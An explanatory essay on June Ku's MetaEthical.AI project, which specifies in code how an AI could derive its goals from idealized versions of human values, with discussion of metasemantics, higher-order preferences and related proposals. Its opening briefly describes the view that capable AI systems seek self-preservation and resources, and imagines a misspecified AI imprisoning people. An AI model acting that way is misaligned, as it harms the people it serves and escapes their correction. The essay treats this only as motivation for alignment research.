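# June Ku's account of values and normativity in MetaEthical.AI

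## What June Ku proposed and the questions it answers

MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to define, in program code, the goals that an ethical artificial intelligence (AI) should have. June Ku, who has a background in academic philosophy and programming, published it in 2019, introducing it in the post *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The code sets out a procedure that starts from a description of human brains and ends with a ranking of possible outcomes for the AI to pursue. It contains no list of moral principles. The procedure is based on the philosophical claim that what a person ought to do or value depends on where their own standards for deciding would lead if they followed them better than they do now.

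Ku took up the problem because of views associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. On these views, greater intelligence does not bring better ethics, and almost any capable system will try to preserve itself and gain resources, whatever its final goal. The choice of goal therefore matters a great deal. Ku argues that writing it down directly is risky because human values have much hidden complexity, and leaving out a single dimension can lead to very undesirable outcomes. For example (the example is not Ku's), if designers list health, comfort and long life but forget freedom, a powerful AI might keep everyone healthy and comfortable but imprisoned. Ku concludes that it is more promising to tell an AI what makes something valuable than to try to list everything that is.

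That moves the work from normative ethics to metaethics. Whether a doctor should lie to a dying patient to spare the patient fear is a question for normative ethics, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may answer it differently. Metaethics is the study of what moral and other normative claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A metaethicist would ask what the utilitarian and the Kantian disagree about, and whether any fact could make one of them right. Ku's code specifies what an AI would have to find out about people to settle whether the doctor should lie, and Ku claims to be neutral on what the AI would find.

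Ku calls this metaethics reductionist. In standard terms, it is a form of reductive naturalism, the view that normative facts exist and are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about minds. This matters for engineering because, if facts about what people ought to value are facts about their minds, an AI with enough information about minds could work them out, and a programmer could specify how.

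Some writers doubt that anyone needs to do this in advance. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* imagines a superintelligent AI that reliably does what its user intends. The post claims that telling this AI to "maximize ethical goodness" would result in a very good world, provided the user already endorses some common-sense democratic metaethics. Part of Ku's question therefore remains, since somebody still has to hold an adequate view of what goodness is.

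### The construction from start to finish

Ku states the AI's goal as a utility function, which represents how an agent ranks possible outcomes. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research must stop treating human preferences as basic, and it questions the assumption that a utility function models human behaviour well. Ku's account is open to the second criticism but less open to the first, because it does not take anyone's present preferences as final.

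Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, released later in 2019, outlines the steps in order. The procedure takes as input a model of the world and a model of each adult human brain in it. These are causal models in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense. Such a model has variables and rules for how each variable depends on others, so one can calculate what would have happened if some variable had been different. The models are also low-level, meaning that they describe physical states and the transitions between them without labelling anything as a belief or a wish.

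The AI first matches each brain to a decision algorithm, which is Ku's model of a brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions instead of physical states. It picks the algorithm that best fits the brain's causal workings while describing them compactly and making the person look as reasonable as possible.

The AI derives a rational utility function from the decision algorithm. This function is roughly the ranking the person would reach by better satisfying their own standards for what to value, so it can differ from their present preferences. Ku has written elsewhere that an AI that optimized human values exactly as they are now might count as unaligned, and that many people hope instead for an idealized version of those values.

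At this stage each ranking still uses the concepts of the brain it came from, which makes two people's rankings hard to compare. One person may want to save "the house where I was born" and another to clear away "the ruin by the river", and the phrases don't show that they refer to the same building. Ku next replaces the concepts with the events and things in the world that they refer to, and calls the results extensional rational utility functions. The AI then combines these functions into one goal.

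### Combining different people's values

The combining step uses a social welfare function, a rule that combines several utility functions into one ranking. Many such rules exist. *Social Welfare Functions*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, contrasts a utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with a prioritarian rule, which gives extra weight to the wellbeing of the worse off. Ku's first version works with rankings instead of amounts of wellbeing. The outline compares the combined ranking to a centre of gravity in the middle of the individual rankings.

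A small example, again not Ku's, illustrates this image. Ana ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C; Ben ranks them A, C, B; and Cleo ranks them B, A, C. One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of outcomes that they put in opposite order. Ana and Ben differ over one pair (B and C), Ana and Cleo over one pair (A and B), and Ben and Cleo over both pairs. With each person counted equally, Ana's ranking has a total distance of 2 from the other two, while Ben's and Cleo's each have a total of 3. The three orders that nobody holds have larger totals, so Ana's order is the centre.

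A commenter on the outline pointed out that a ranking of this kind cannot settle choices between gambles, and asked how the AI would choose between the median outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI should then take the median outcome if it is worth 9, but gamble if it is worth 1. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the choice by itself. This is a serious gap because an agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to faces gambles nearly all the time.

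Ku conceded the point ("Nice catch") and said that the utility functions would have to rank lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities, and not just outcomes. This is a standard repair, because a preference for a gamble over a sure thing is evidence of how far apart the outcomes are in value, and enough consistent preferences of this sort fix the relative size of every gap for that person. But it complicates the search for a centre. Even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, so counting pairs no longer works as a measure of distance.

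The same comment pointed out that the compromise also depends on how the model divides the world into outcomes, a problem the repair does not fix. Suppose A is split into two variants, A1 and A2, that all three people regard as equally good. Ana and Cleo now differ over two pairs, A1 and B as well as A2 and B, while Ana and Ben still differ over one. The distances have changed even though nobody's values have, and in a closer case such a split can move the centre. Ku replied that the initial version assumes a given division of the world, supplied by an oracle or by whatever model the AI has inferred.

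Somebody must also decide whom to include. The outline applies the rule to adult human brains, so children, animals and people not yet born have no ranking of their own and count only as far as the adults' rational values give them weight. The code takes the set of brains as a parameter, which a programmer could easily enlarge, but the procedure doesn't determine whether to do so. This choice and the choice of a social welfare function both look like questions of normative ethics, which makes Ku's official neutrality hard to maintain here.

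### What exists and what it assumes

The 2019 release consists of code in setlX, a little-known programming language built on set theory, with philosophical comments between the procedures. Ku chose it over ordinary mathematical notation because programming came more easily and because a compiler could catch mistakes. This choice meant that Ku did not defend each philosophical step to the standard of academic philosophy or relate it to the existing literature, and Ku apologizes for this in the introductory post. The outline, then about 4,800 words long, was meant to be more readable. Ku released it ahead of a question session on 4 December 2019 with a working group on AI and philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley. A recorded talk from April 2021, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), spends less time on technical detail and more on the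 intuitions behind the project.

Ku describes the project as an initial prototype. Ku estimated in 2019 that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, a short program that checks a procedure against a case with a known answer. The tests generally covered the easier procedures and simpler cases, because code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The figure therefore gives little assurance about the central procedures. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor, and thought of the project as a scaffold in which a critic could replace one philosophical component and keep the rest.

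The introductory post sums up the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No machine could run it, but it defines ideal performance exactly. "Friendliness" is an older term for being safe and beneficial to humans. AIXI takes its reward as given, and Ku's construction is meant to define, at the same level of idealization, what an AI ought to pursue.

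Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. These assumptions separate the question of what the right goal is from how a real machine could find it. One commenter on the 2019 post thought the assumptions made the approach unworkable in practice, though it might still serve, like AIXI, as a model of the ideal. Another expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as one that maps each brain to its rational self's values.

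Ku asked for a specific function and named only one uncomputable part, the calculation of Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, and the code uses it to judge how compactly a decision algorithm describes a brain. Ku said that a finite approximation could replace this calculation and that the rest should be computable, though the computation required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

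This is a good answer to the charge that the procedure is undefined, provided the code does what Ku intends. It does not show that the procedure is feasible. When the commenter asked whether the method presupposes emulations of whole human brains, Ku answered "more or less" and explained that the procedure uses a brain's responses to all possible inputs. A system that receives only 300 yes-or-no signals has about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By 2021 Ku was describing an eventual scaled-down version that would use heuristics and make its best guess from ordinary data about humans. Ku defends the full version by arguing that the AI needs an accurate concept of what its guesses approximate. It is still unknown how good any such approximation would be.

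### How others have rated the project

The warmest assessments come from forum comments. One reader in 2019 called it important work and said that even a schema for friendly AI has great value. In October 2025, a commenter on a post by Jesper L., *Reminder: Morality Is Unsolved* (2025), called MetaEthical.AI "arguably the most serious attempt to develop CEV in detail". CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A reply used the name Mitchell, so the commenter was probably the forum user Mitchell_Porter, who discusses CEV in several of his collected comments. The commenter ranked Ku's work without examining it, and Jesper L. replied by asking how far away anything practical was.

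Critics have objected on two grounds. *Formal Alignment: What It Is, and Some Proposals* holds that a goal should lead to good outcomes whatever system pursues it. A commenter on the post argued that MetaEthical.AI fails this standard because it describes the agent's machinery. The outline suggests instead that the machinery described is that of the human brains that supply the values, and that in principle any sufficiently capable system could pursue the resulting goal.

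The other objection, that Ku's proposal assumes too much about metaethics, is harder to answer. A commenter on the 2021 talk was unconvinced by Ku's stronger assumptions and preferred an earlier scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which leaves more of the metaethics open. A commenter in the 2025 thread agreed with Ku that metaethics is central to alignment and neglected, but warned that every metaethical theory on offer is controversial and that an alignment plan built on a mistaken one would probably make matters worse.

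Ku had already expressed sympathy in 2021 with the worry that a programmed metaethics might be brittle. Ku proposed that the system check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in its code, and ideally revise the theory if it does not. The check is only as reliable as the system's account of what people mean by their words and thoughts, so the system would depend much less on Ku's metaethics and more on Ku's metasemantics, the theory of what makes a thought or word mean what it does.

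## How a brain comes to have beliefs and values

Ku's metasemantics has to supply rules for finding beliefs and desires in a low-level model of a brain. Ku takes the functionalist view that a physical state counts as a belief or desire when it plays the right role, meaning that it has the right causes and effects. Suppose (the example is not Ku's) that seeing rain puts a person's brain into a state that makes them take an umbrella if they want to stay dry and leave it at home if they want to get wet. A functionalist would call that state a belief that it is raining.

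Eliminativists accept the same physics but conclude that the mental states do not exist. Ku argues against them in a discussion of consciousness. Eliminativists and reductionists both expect a physical explanation of consciousness, but eliminativists infer that it does not exist, while reductionists infer that it is a physical phenomenon somewhat different from what people had supposed. Ku argues that reduction adds nothing to what exists, since it only allows new names for combinations of the same stuff. It also lets an interpreter treat people as often right when they talk about their minds, whereas eliminativism makes them wrong nearly all the time.

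Ku's other argument is about value. If there were no suffering, suffering could not be bad, so an eliminativist who thinks only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter seems committed to the view that nothing matters. This shows that eliminativism has an unwelcome consequence, but not that it is false, because the world might lack some of the things people care about.

An eliminativist may also hold that something bad could be going on in a person with a burnt hand even if "conscious experience" refers to nothing. The philosopher Kammerer, a materialist, supports this position by arguing that conscious states have no distinctive role in grounding value compared with their closest non-conscious counterparts. Ku could answer that this bad state is what a reductionist means by suffering, and then the dispute would be largely about words. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *eliminativist approach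 to consciousness* even presents reductionism and eliminativism as two perspectives on a single view.

### Fitting a decision algorithm to a brain

Functionalism is only as precise as its account of "the right role". Ku takes parts of that account from the philosophers David Chalmers, who worked out when a physical system implements a computation, and Daniel Dennett, who worked out what it is to treat something as a believer. The resulting criteria appear in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

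Ku first requires a function that maps brain states to states of the decision algorithm, such that two routes from a brain state always lead to the same result. The definition of implementation in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) clarifies the two routes. One is to let the physical system run for a step and then translate its new state into the formal description. The other is to translate its present state and then apply the formal rule. Suppose the mapping translates two brain states as "believes it is raining and wants to stay dry", but one leads to taking the umbrella and the other to leaving it. The formal rule gives the same outcome for both, so the routes give different results for at least one of them, and the mapping fails.

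The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mappings of this kind are far too easy to find. He took an ordinary object, such as a rock, and divided the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so one can call its states in the odd-numbered stages A and its states in the even-numbered stages B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, like a machine that alternates between two states. The same method works for any simple machine, so if minds are computations, it might imply that the rock has a mind.

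Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that an implementation must also match what the machine would have done in other circumstances. A must still lead to B if the surroundings were slightly different, and the machine's rules for states it never entered need physical counterparts too. Pearl's causal models suit this requirement because they also cover circumstances that never arise.

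Chalmers concedes that this reply does not go far enough. Anything that contains a reliable clock, and a dial that stays where someone puts it, still implements every simple machine without inputs. A system is much less likely to implement a computation by accident if the computation's states have many interacting parts. With 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each, there are 10^1000 states, and the system must make the correct transition from every one of them. Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states has a chance of less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000) of satisfying this requirement.

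Even a strict mapping leaves many candidate algorithms. Every physical system implements a machine with only one state, and a complex system implements many machines at once. Chalmers mentions that his desktop computer was running both a text editor and a clock program, and he denies that an object has one canonical computation. Ku therefore needs further criteria to choose among the algorithms that fit.

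One of them is compression of the brain's transition function, the complete rule for which state follows which. Without it, a candidate could copy the brain and assign a separate "belief" to each pattern of firing nerve cells, which would fit perfectly but explain nothing. If a choice depends on 20 yes-or-no signals, a full table of responses has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, but the rule "take the umbrella if most of the signals indicate rain" takes one line.

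The algorithm should also be probabilistically coherent. This counts against an interpretation that gives someone a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.7 that it is raining and 0.6 that it is not, since the two should add up to 1. Ku extends the requirement to the causal models the person represents. If someone thinks rain always wets the street and has a credence of 0.7 in rain, their credence in a wet street should be at least 0.7.

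Instrumental rationality means making decisions that serve one's preferences, given one's beliefs. If a woman goes to the kitchen every morning to make coffee, she probably does not believe that the coffee is in the shed. Ku applies the same test to higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide. It would be a poor interpretation of the woman to say that fairness is her standard for revising her wants, but that she regularly revises them in ways she considers unfair.

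These criteria alone would favour an algorithm that explains very little. The one-state machine is extremely compact, and it has no inconsistent beliefs or failed plans because it has no beliefs or plans. Ku's last criterion, ambition, favours algorithms that explain as much as possible. It rules out an algorithm that describes a single reflex and leaves the rest of the person's behaviour to be explained by physiology.

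### When charity and fit conflict

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku uses the philosophers' term "charity" for the preference for interpretations that make a person look reasonable. Dennett's method of predicting behavior depends on charity. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) says that one can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts or, more easily, by assuming that it will work as designed. With people, one usually adopts the intentional stance, which means treating the person as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires they ought to have given their place in the world and their purpose, and predicting that they will act accordingly. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require.

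For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict with this strategy, reliably and in a great many cases, is a believer in the full sense. Ku also requires the brain's inner causal workings to match the interpretation.

Charity can conflict with fit, as in this invented case. Paul wants to arrive alive when he visits his daughter, yet he always drives, although flying is safer. When asked, he says that flying is safer. He would also bet on it, and he advises his daughter to fly. The charitable explanation for his driving is that he believes flying is more dangerous. An algorithm containing that false belief gets only the driving right out of these four responses, so it fails the mapping test, and ambition prevents an interpreter from saving it by ignoring Paul's bets and advice. If Paul instead knows that flying is safer but panics at the thought of it, all four responses come out right,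 but he is no longer instrumentally rational.

An interpreter can still treat Paul as rational by attributing one more desire to him, a wish to avoid flying that outweighs the risk of driving. Paul then drives because, all things considered, he prefers to. Extra desires of this kind can make almost any behaviour rational, and only the preference for compressed explanations rules them out. It may not rule out this one, since an explanation that includes the panic also needs extra description.

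The choice matters for Ku's purpose because it determines whether an AI treats Paul's fear as an obstacle to what he values, by attributing panic to him, or as one of his values, by attributing the extra desire. Paul's higher-order standards might later count against that desire, but the AI has to find those standards by the same criteria, so the same ambiguity can recur. Dennett does not resolve it, because he sets irrationality aside as a source of "particularly knotty problems of interpretation". Ku asks for the algorithm that best satisfies all the criteria together, and in cases like Paul's the answer depends on how the criteria are weighted.

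### From sensations to outside things

At this point the AI has found which of a brain's inner symbols lead to which others and to which decisions. Ku calls this the syntax of the brain's mental content. Having only the syntax is like knowing the grammar of a language without knowing what any word means. Ku builds meaning up from sense data, which are elementary sensory states such as a patch of red. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other content consists of logical and causal combinations of them.

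A logical symbol could acquire its meaning from the way a thinker uses it. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol for "and". The symbol means "and" if accepting both P and Q leads the thinker to accept their combination, and accepting the combination leads the thinker to accept each part.

For the causal part, Ku again uses Pearl's models, this time to describe the models that a brain itself uses. For example, a person in a garden might have a red sensation and a sweet smell. She expects the red to vanish and the smell to remain if she shuts her eyes, and both to disappear if a neighbour carries off the rose. She would have no reason to expect this if she thought only in terms of separate sensations. The expectation makes sense if she represents a common cause of the two, so the best interpretation attributes to her a thought about "the cause of this red and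 this smell". That cause is in fact the rose. Ku claims that a brain's thoughts come to refer to outside things through this kind of reasoning, and that its desires come to be about outside things in the same way.

Two thoughts can pick out the same things and still differ in meaning. Ku's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well apply to exactly the same animals. The thoughts differ in their intensions, where an intension is roughly a function that takes a possible world and returns what the thought refers to in that world. In a world where some animals have hearts but no kidneys, the two functions return different sets. Ku later replaces people's concepts with their referents, which amounts to applying these functions to the actual world.

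Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist and contrasts it with causal theories of reference, on which a thought refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. An intension does not depend on the surroundings, so it can help explain behaviour from inside the brain. Explaining a hand movement by the distant object a thought refers to would, in Ku's words, look like "spooky action at a distance". A drawback of the approach is that if reference depends on a person's own descriptions, mistaken descriptions can lead to the wrong object or to none, and people are often mistaken about the things they care about.

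### Does the brain settle what a desire is about?

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk doubted that anything inside the head could determine what a brain values. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that bends with temperature and opens or closes a switch. Whether its goal is to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. To find out whether two thermostats have conflicting goals, one would have to trace their wires.

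The commenter then imagined a new superintelligence that first meets a wireheaded human, one with a device that directly stimulates the brain's pleasure centres. It might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The brains are basically the same in both cases, and only the surroundings differ.

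Ku replied that the simplest systems with any content refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, the thermostat has no goal about the room for its wires to determine. The reply also suggests an answer about the wireheaded human, although Ku did not state it. Ku's procedure examines a brain's responses to all possible inputs, including those the device blocks. If the brain would reason about children and food when it encountered them, its desires can be about children and food even while the device is running. This is an advantage over an AI that judges people by their current situation.

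The reply departs, however, from Dennett, who is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room has reached the desired temperature, and who attributes beliefs partly according to a system's place in the world. The commenter is closer to Dennett here than Ku is. Ku's position also carries a risk for simple desires such as hunger or the wish for comfort. If the best explanation of such a desire needs nothing beyond sensations, the desire is about sensations, and a device that produced them would satisfy it. Whether people want more than the sensations would then depend on their other desires and on their standards for what to want.

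The commenter accepted that descriptions matter but raised a different objection, using a demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The demon knows the exact physical state of the world and calculates the future from it. It could predict which button a person will press, along with the microscopic state of the person's brain, without thinking about wants or beliefs. Ku had argued that a brain has thoughts about outside things when attributing those thoughts to it better explains how it works. The commenter asked for whom the explanation is better, since an AI with the unlimited computation that Ku assumes would be very like the demon. Ku's collected comments include no reply.

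Dennett had faced this problem decades earlier. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, the objection came from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the version discussed in *The intentional stance*, Martians can calculate humanity's future from physics. Dennett answers that they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. For example, people can agree to meet at noon by letter, by telephone or with a nod. These events have little in common physically, yet each leads two people to the same place at the same time. The Martians could predict every case without noticing that all of them were agreements to meet.

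Ku can use this answer because compression does not depend on an observer's limitations. In a given programming language, the shortest description of a brain's transition function has the same length for a demon as for a psychologist. Changing the language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, though that can reverse the order of two candidates with similar lengths.

Charity is harder to defend in this way. The demon could grant that the patterns exist and still ask why we should prefer an interpretation that makes Paul more rational to a shorter one. It is also unclear how much the reality of a pattern establishes, and the debate continues, as the title of McAllister's (2026) chapter, *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, indicates. If every pattern is real, being real does not distinguish beliefs and desires from the many other patterns in a brain.

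An AI built to Ku's design would not choose its own standard of explanation, because the code specifies one, but that standard might not be right. The commenter wanted to tell the demon to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. Ku, who regards much of philosophy as conceptual analysis, could say that the criteria are an attempt to state those standards. If so, the criteria would have to match what people say, on reflection, about particular cases. Many people would hesitate over whether Paul's fear is a malfunction or something he wants, so the AI could not learn from them how to weigh charity against the other criteria.

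## Higher-order preferences and the idealized agent

On Ku's view, an AI needs a person's higher-order decision criteria to work out what that person ought to value, even if it has already worked out everything they believe and want. These criteria are the person's standards for deciding what to value or how to decide, as opposed to what to do. Ku treats them as a second utility function. A higher-order decision changes the agent's values or way of deciding, and it is optimal if it maximizes this higher-order utility, just as an ordinary decision, which produces an action, is optimal if it maximizes ordinary utility.

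Suppose Mara awards small grants for a charity and favours applicants from her home town. She also holds that nobody should treat people differently on arbitrary grounds. She once noticed that untidy handwriting put her off an applicant, decided that handwriting wasn't a good reason, and stopped minding it. Her standard against arbitrary distinctions is one of her criteria because she uses it in this way to revise what she values. It would still be one if she had never put it into words.

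A criterion need not be a strong desire. Mara's wish to help people from her town may be her strongest motive when she reads applications, but its strength only helps to explain what she does. A criterion also differs from a considered opinion. If Mara has thought about her favouritism and concluded that it is a decent kind of loyalty, she reached that opinion by applying her standards, and she may have applied them badly, perhaps because the conclusion suited her. Ku has said that conscious desires and first-order views do not matter much unless they are backed by "the standards we implicitly appeal to when reflecting".

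The nearest idea in earlier philosophy is the second-order volition. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and has a second-order volition: he wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also feel torn, but he does not care which desire moves him. Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition, since a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand them better, without wanting to act on it.

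A volition picks out a desire to act on, whereas a criterion is a basis for judging desires. Frankfurt places no essential restriction on the grounds for volitions, and allows that people may form them capriciously. Mara could want her loyalty to guide her for no reason at all, even though that desire fails her own standard.

### Where the authority comes from

Frankfurt's unwilling addict makes one desire "more truly his own" by siding with it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks how a second-order volition can do this when it is just another desire. It only adds one more contender to the conflict, and the addict could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. A third-order desire might favour one of the second-order desires, but the same question arises about it.

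Frankfurt had foreseen this regress. He replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further does not show why this desire, rather than another, should represent him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains this as having no still higher aversion to the higher-order desire. But a brainwashed person might be perfectly satisfied, which the encyclopedia's main entry, *Personal Autonomy* (2002), gives as a reason to doubt that harmony among a person's present attitudes is enough for self-government.

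A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* raised a similar challenge to Ku's criteria, pointing out that preferences about preferences are still preferences. Ku has a partial answer, since a criterion differs from other preferences in that agents use it to revise their other values. Mara uses her criterion to decide whether to keep her wish to help her town, rather than weighing the criterion against that wish when she chooses which grant to sign.

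Ku holds that we can judge a criterion rational or irrational only by invoking another criterion, or the same one if it is reflective, meaning that it applies to itself. For example, "Hold only standards that you can apply consistently" is reflective because we can ask whether we apply it consistently. Watson takes a similar view of values. He holds that a person can disown one set of ends only from the standpoint of another, and that someone who disowned all of them would have no standpoint left. If this is right, nobody can demand a reason for caring about any of their criteria without relying on a criterion to recognize a good answer.

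This stops the regress, since a brain has only finitely many criteria, but it also means that a poor standard can pass its own test. For example, "Accept whatever standards the elders teach" passes if the elders teach it. Ku mostly rejects norms that are universal to all agents, so only the believer's own criteria could count against such a standard.

### Simulating where a person's criteria lead

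Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made more optimal higher-order decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A distortion is a change in an agent's values that does not come from satisfying its higher-order criteria.

Ku first tried the most direct way to compute this function, which is to extract the criteria from the brain and apply them, but came to think that the brain is too messy for this. In the final specification, the AI instead simulates all possible continuations of the agent. A continuation is one possible course of the agent's thinking, starting from its present state. In one continuation Mara might read moral philosophy for years, and in another she might never think about her grants again. A social welfare function then combines the continuations' utility functions into one. Ku also uses this kind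 of rule to combine different people's values.

Ku calls this a parliamentary procedure. The members of the parliament are continuations of a single person, and their votes carry unequal weight. The weight depends on three things:

- optimality of prescriptions, which is how well the continuation's higher-order decisions satisfy the criteria
- agential identity, which is how far the continuation is free of distortion and so still speaks for the original agent
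- likelihood, which is how probable the continuation is.

Agential identity is necessary because the AI has to simulate a brain in some circumstances, and those circumstances can themselves change the simulated person. Years of simulated solitude might make Mara bitter, and that bitterness would not be evidence of where her standards lead. Ku wants to uncover the person's own dispositions instead of those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

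Ku's posts give no formula for combining the weights. The simplest choice is to multiply them, as in this invented calculation for Mara:

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she reasons her way to equal treatment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 59% |
| B: she keeps her habit of favouritism | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.162 | 39% |
| C: someone manipulates her into lasting favouritism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 2% |

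If the rule simply follows the greater weight, equal treatment wins by 59% to 41%, although B is twice as likely as A. Without agential identity, the products would be 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. C's share would rise to 17% and A's would fall to half, so the vote would be a tie.

The result also depends on multiplying the three weights. Adding them instead gives A 2.1 points, B 1.8 and C 1.1, and favouritism then wins by 58% to 42%. Multiplication seems closer to Ku's purpose, because a high probability should not make up for a continuation being very unlike the original person. Still, a complete specification has to fix the formula, since the choice can determine what a person "really" values.

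### Whose criteria score a continuation

C's score of 0.9 for optimality makes sense only if the AI uses the criteria that C has after the manipulation, by which favouritism is good. If the AI uses the original Mara's criteria, by which her conduct in C is wrong, C might score 0.1. Its share would then be about 0.2%, or 2% without agential identity, so agential identity would make little difference.

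In the comments on *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku says that the procedure favours continuations that better satisfy "the agent's own" criteria, which most naturally means the original agent's criteria. If only those count, the AI penalizes people for improving their standards. Suppose Mara reflects on what makes a distinction arbitrary and comes to see that judging people by their accent is arbitrary too. She reached the new standard by applying her old criteria, yet a continuation in which she follows it could score lower than one in which she keeps the old standard.

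A third possibility is to score each change by the criteria the agent holds just before it. Mara's new view of accents would pass, because she reached it using her existing standard. The manipulation in C would fail when it replaced her criteria, but her later decisions would pass by the new ones. C could therefore still have a high average for optimality, and agential identity would be needed to detect the one illegitimate step. Both weights have a purpose on this reading, but Ku does not say in the comments whether it is the intended one.

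### Bias and taste

A commenter on the 2019 summary doubted that anyone could draw the line between distortions and rational changes, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste." The commenter added that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique, so removing the distortions might leave everyone with the same values.

Ku replied that noise, biases and mere associations are only examples of what the definition will probably cover. The definition's test is whether a change came from satisfying the agent's criteria. It does not cover every kind of irrationality. If Mara rejects one of her criteria on reflection, that criterion was not a distortion. Ku compared it to a reason that had some force until other reasons overruled it.

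Ku's account answers a complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about some theories of self-government. A theory that just stipulates which influences "pervert" someone's reasoning doesn't explain why those influences are a threat and others are not. Ku has a general test, which can give different results for different people. Suppose two men come to love a song because it was playing when they fell in love. One thinks that tastes should have nothing to do with such accidents, while the other welcomes any taste that comes from his own history. By Ku's test, the change could be a distortion in the first man but not in the second.

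Ku's answer to the worry about uniqueness follows from this. Ku expects people's criteria to overlap a good deal because of their shared evolution, and to differ subtly because of development and environment. Even a norm that everyone shares can preserve differences if it takes a person's current state into account. A musician and a carpenter who both followed the norm "Develop the talents you have" would develop different skills. Existing quirks are also fairly safe, because a distortion is a change from the present state. The men already love the song, so that love survives unless one of their criteria counts against it.

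The definition fits less well with tastes that people have yet to acquire. If someone with no standards about music comes to like jazz by chance, they have changed for a reason unrelated to their criteria. A strict reading of the definition counts that as a distortion, although most people would call it an ordinary part of life. Ku could say that many people have a criterion in favor of harmless new tastes, but whether they do is an empirical question.

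It may also be hard to tell from a brain which attitudes are criteria. Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring by the source of the attitude, not its object. He warns that a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgment, so that they consider its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. An aversion may also seem like a value but come only from upbringing, as when someone recoils from divorce but sees no reason to stay married. An AI that mistook either attitude for a criterion would use the wrong standard to score every continuation.

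### Coherent extrapolated volition and Christiano's proposal

Ku's procedure is a form of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The best-known earlier proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). Under that proposal, the AI would act where people's wishes would agree if they knew more and thought faster, and were also more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together.

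The wish to be a certain kind of person resembles a higher-order criterion, and Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish. But Yudkowsky names greater knowledge and faster thinking as improvements in advance, whereas Ku uses each person's own criteria to decide what counts as an improvement. Ku also idealizes people one at a time, then combines the results. If Mara would change her mind only through years of argument with people from other towns, Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up together covers this directly, while in Ku's version the argument has to happen within some of her own continuations. Where idealized people still disagree, Yudkowsky's AI would hold back, while Ku's would look for a compromise.

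*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) defines a goal for an AI as the output of an immense hypothetical computation. Roughly, the computation simulates a particular human who has an extremely powerful computer and ample time to think, and the AI's utility is whatever value this person finally reports. The person could use the time to study ethics or to build simulated helpers. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He later raised the concern, which also applies to Ku's goal, that a powerful AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

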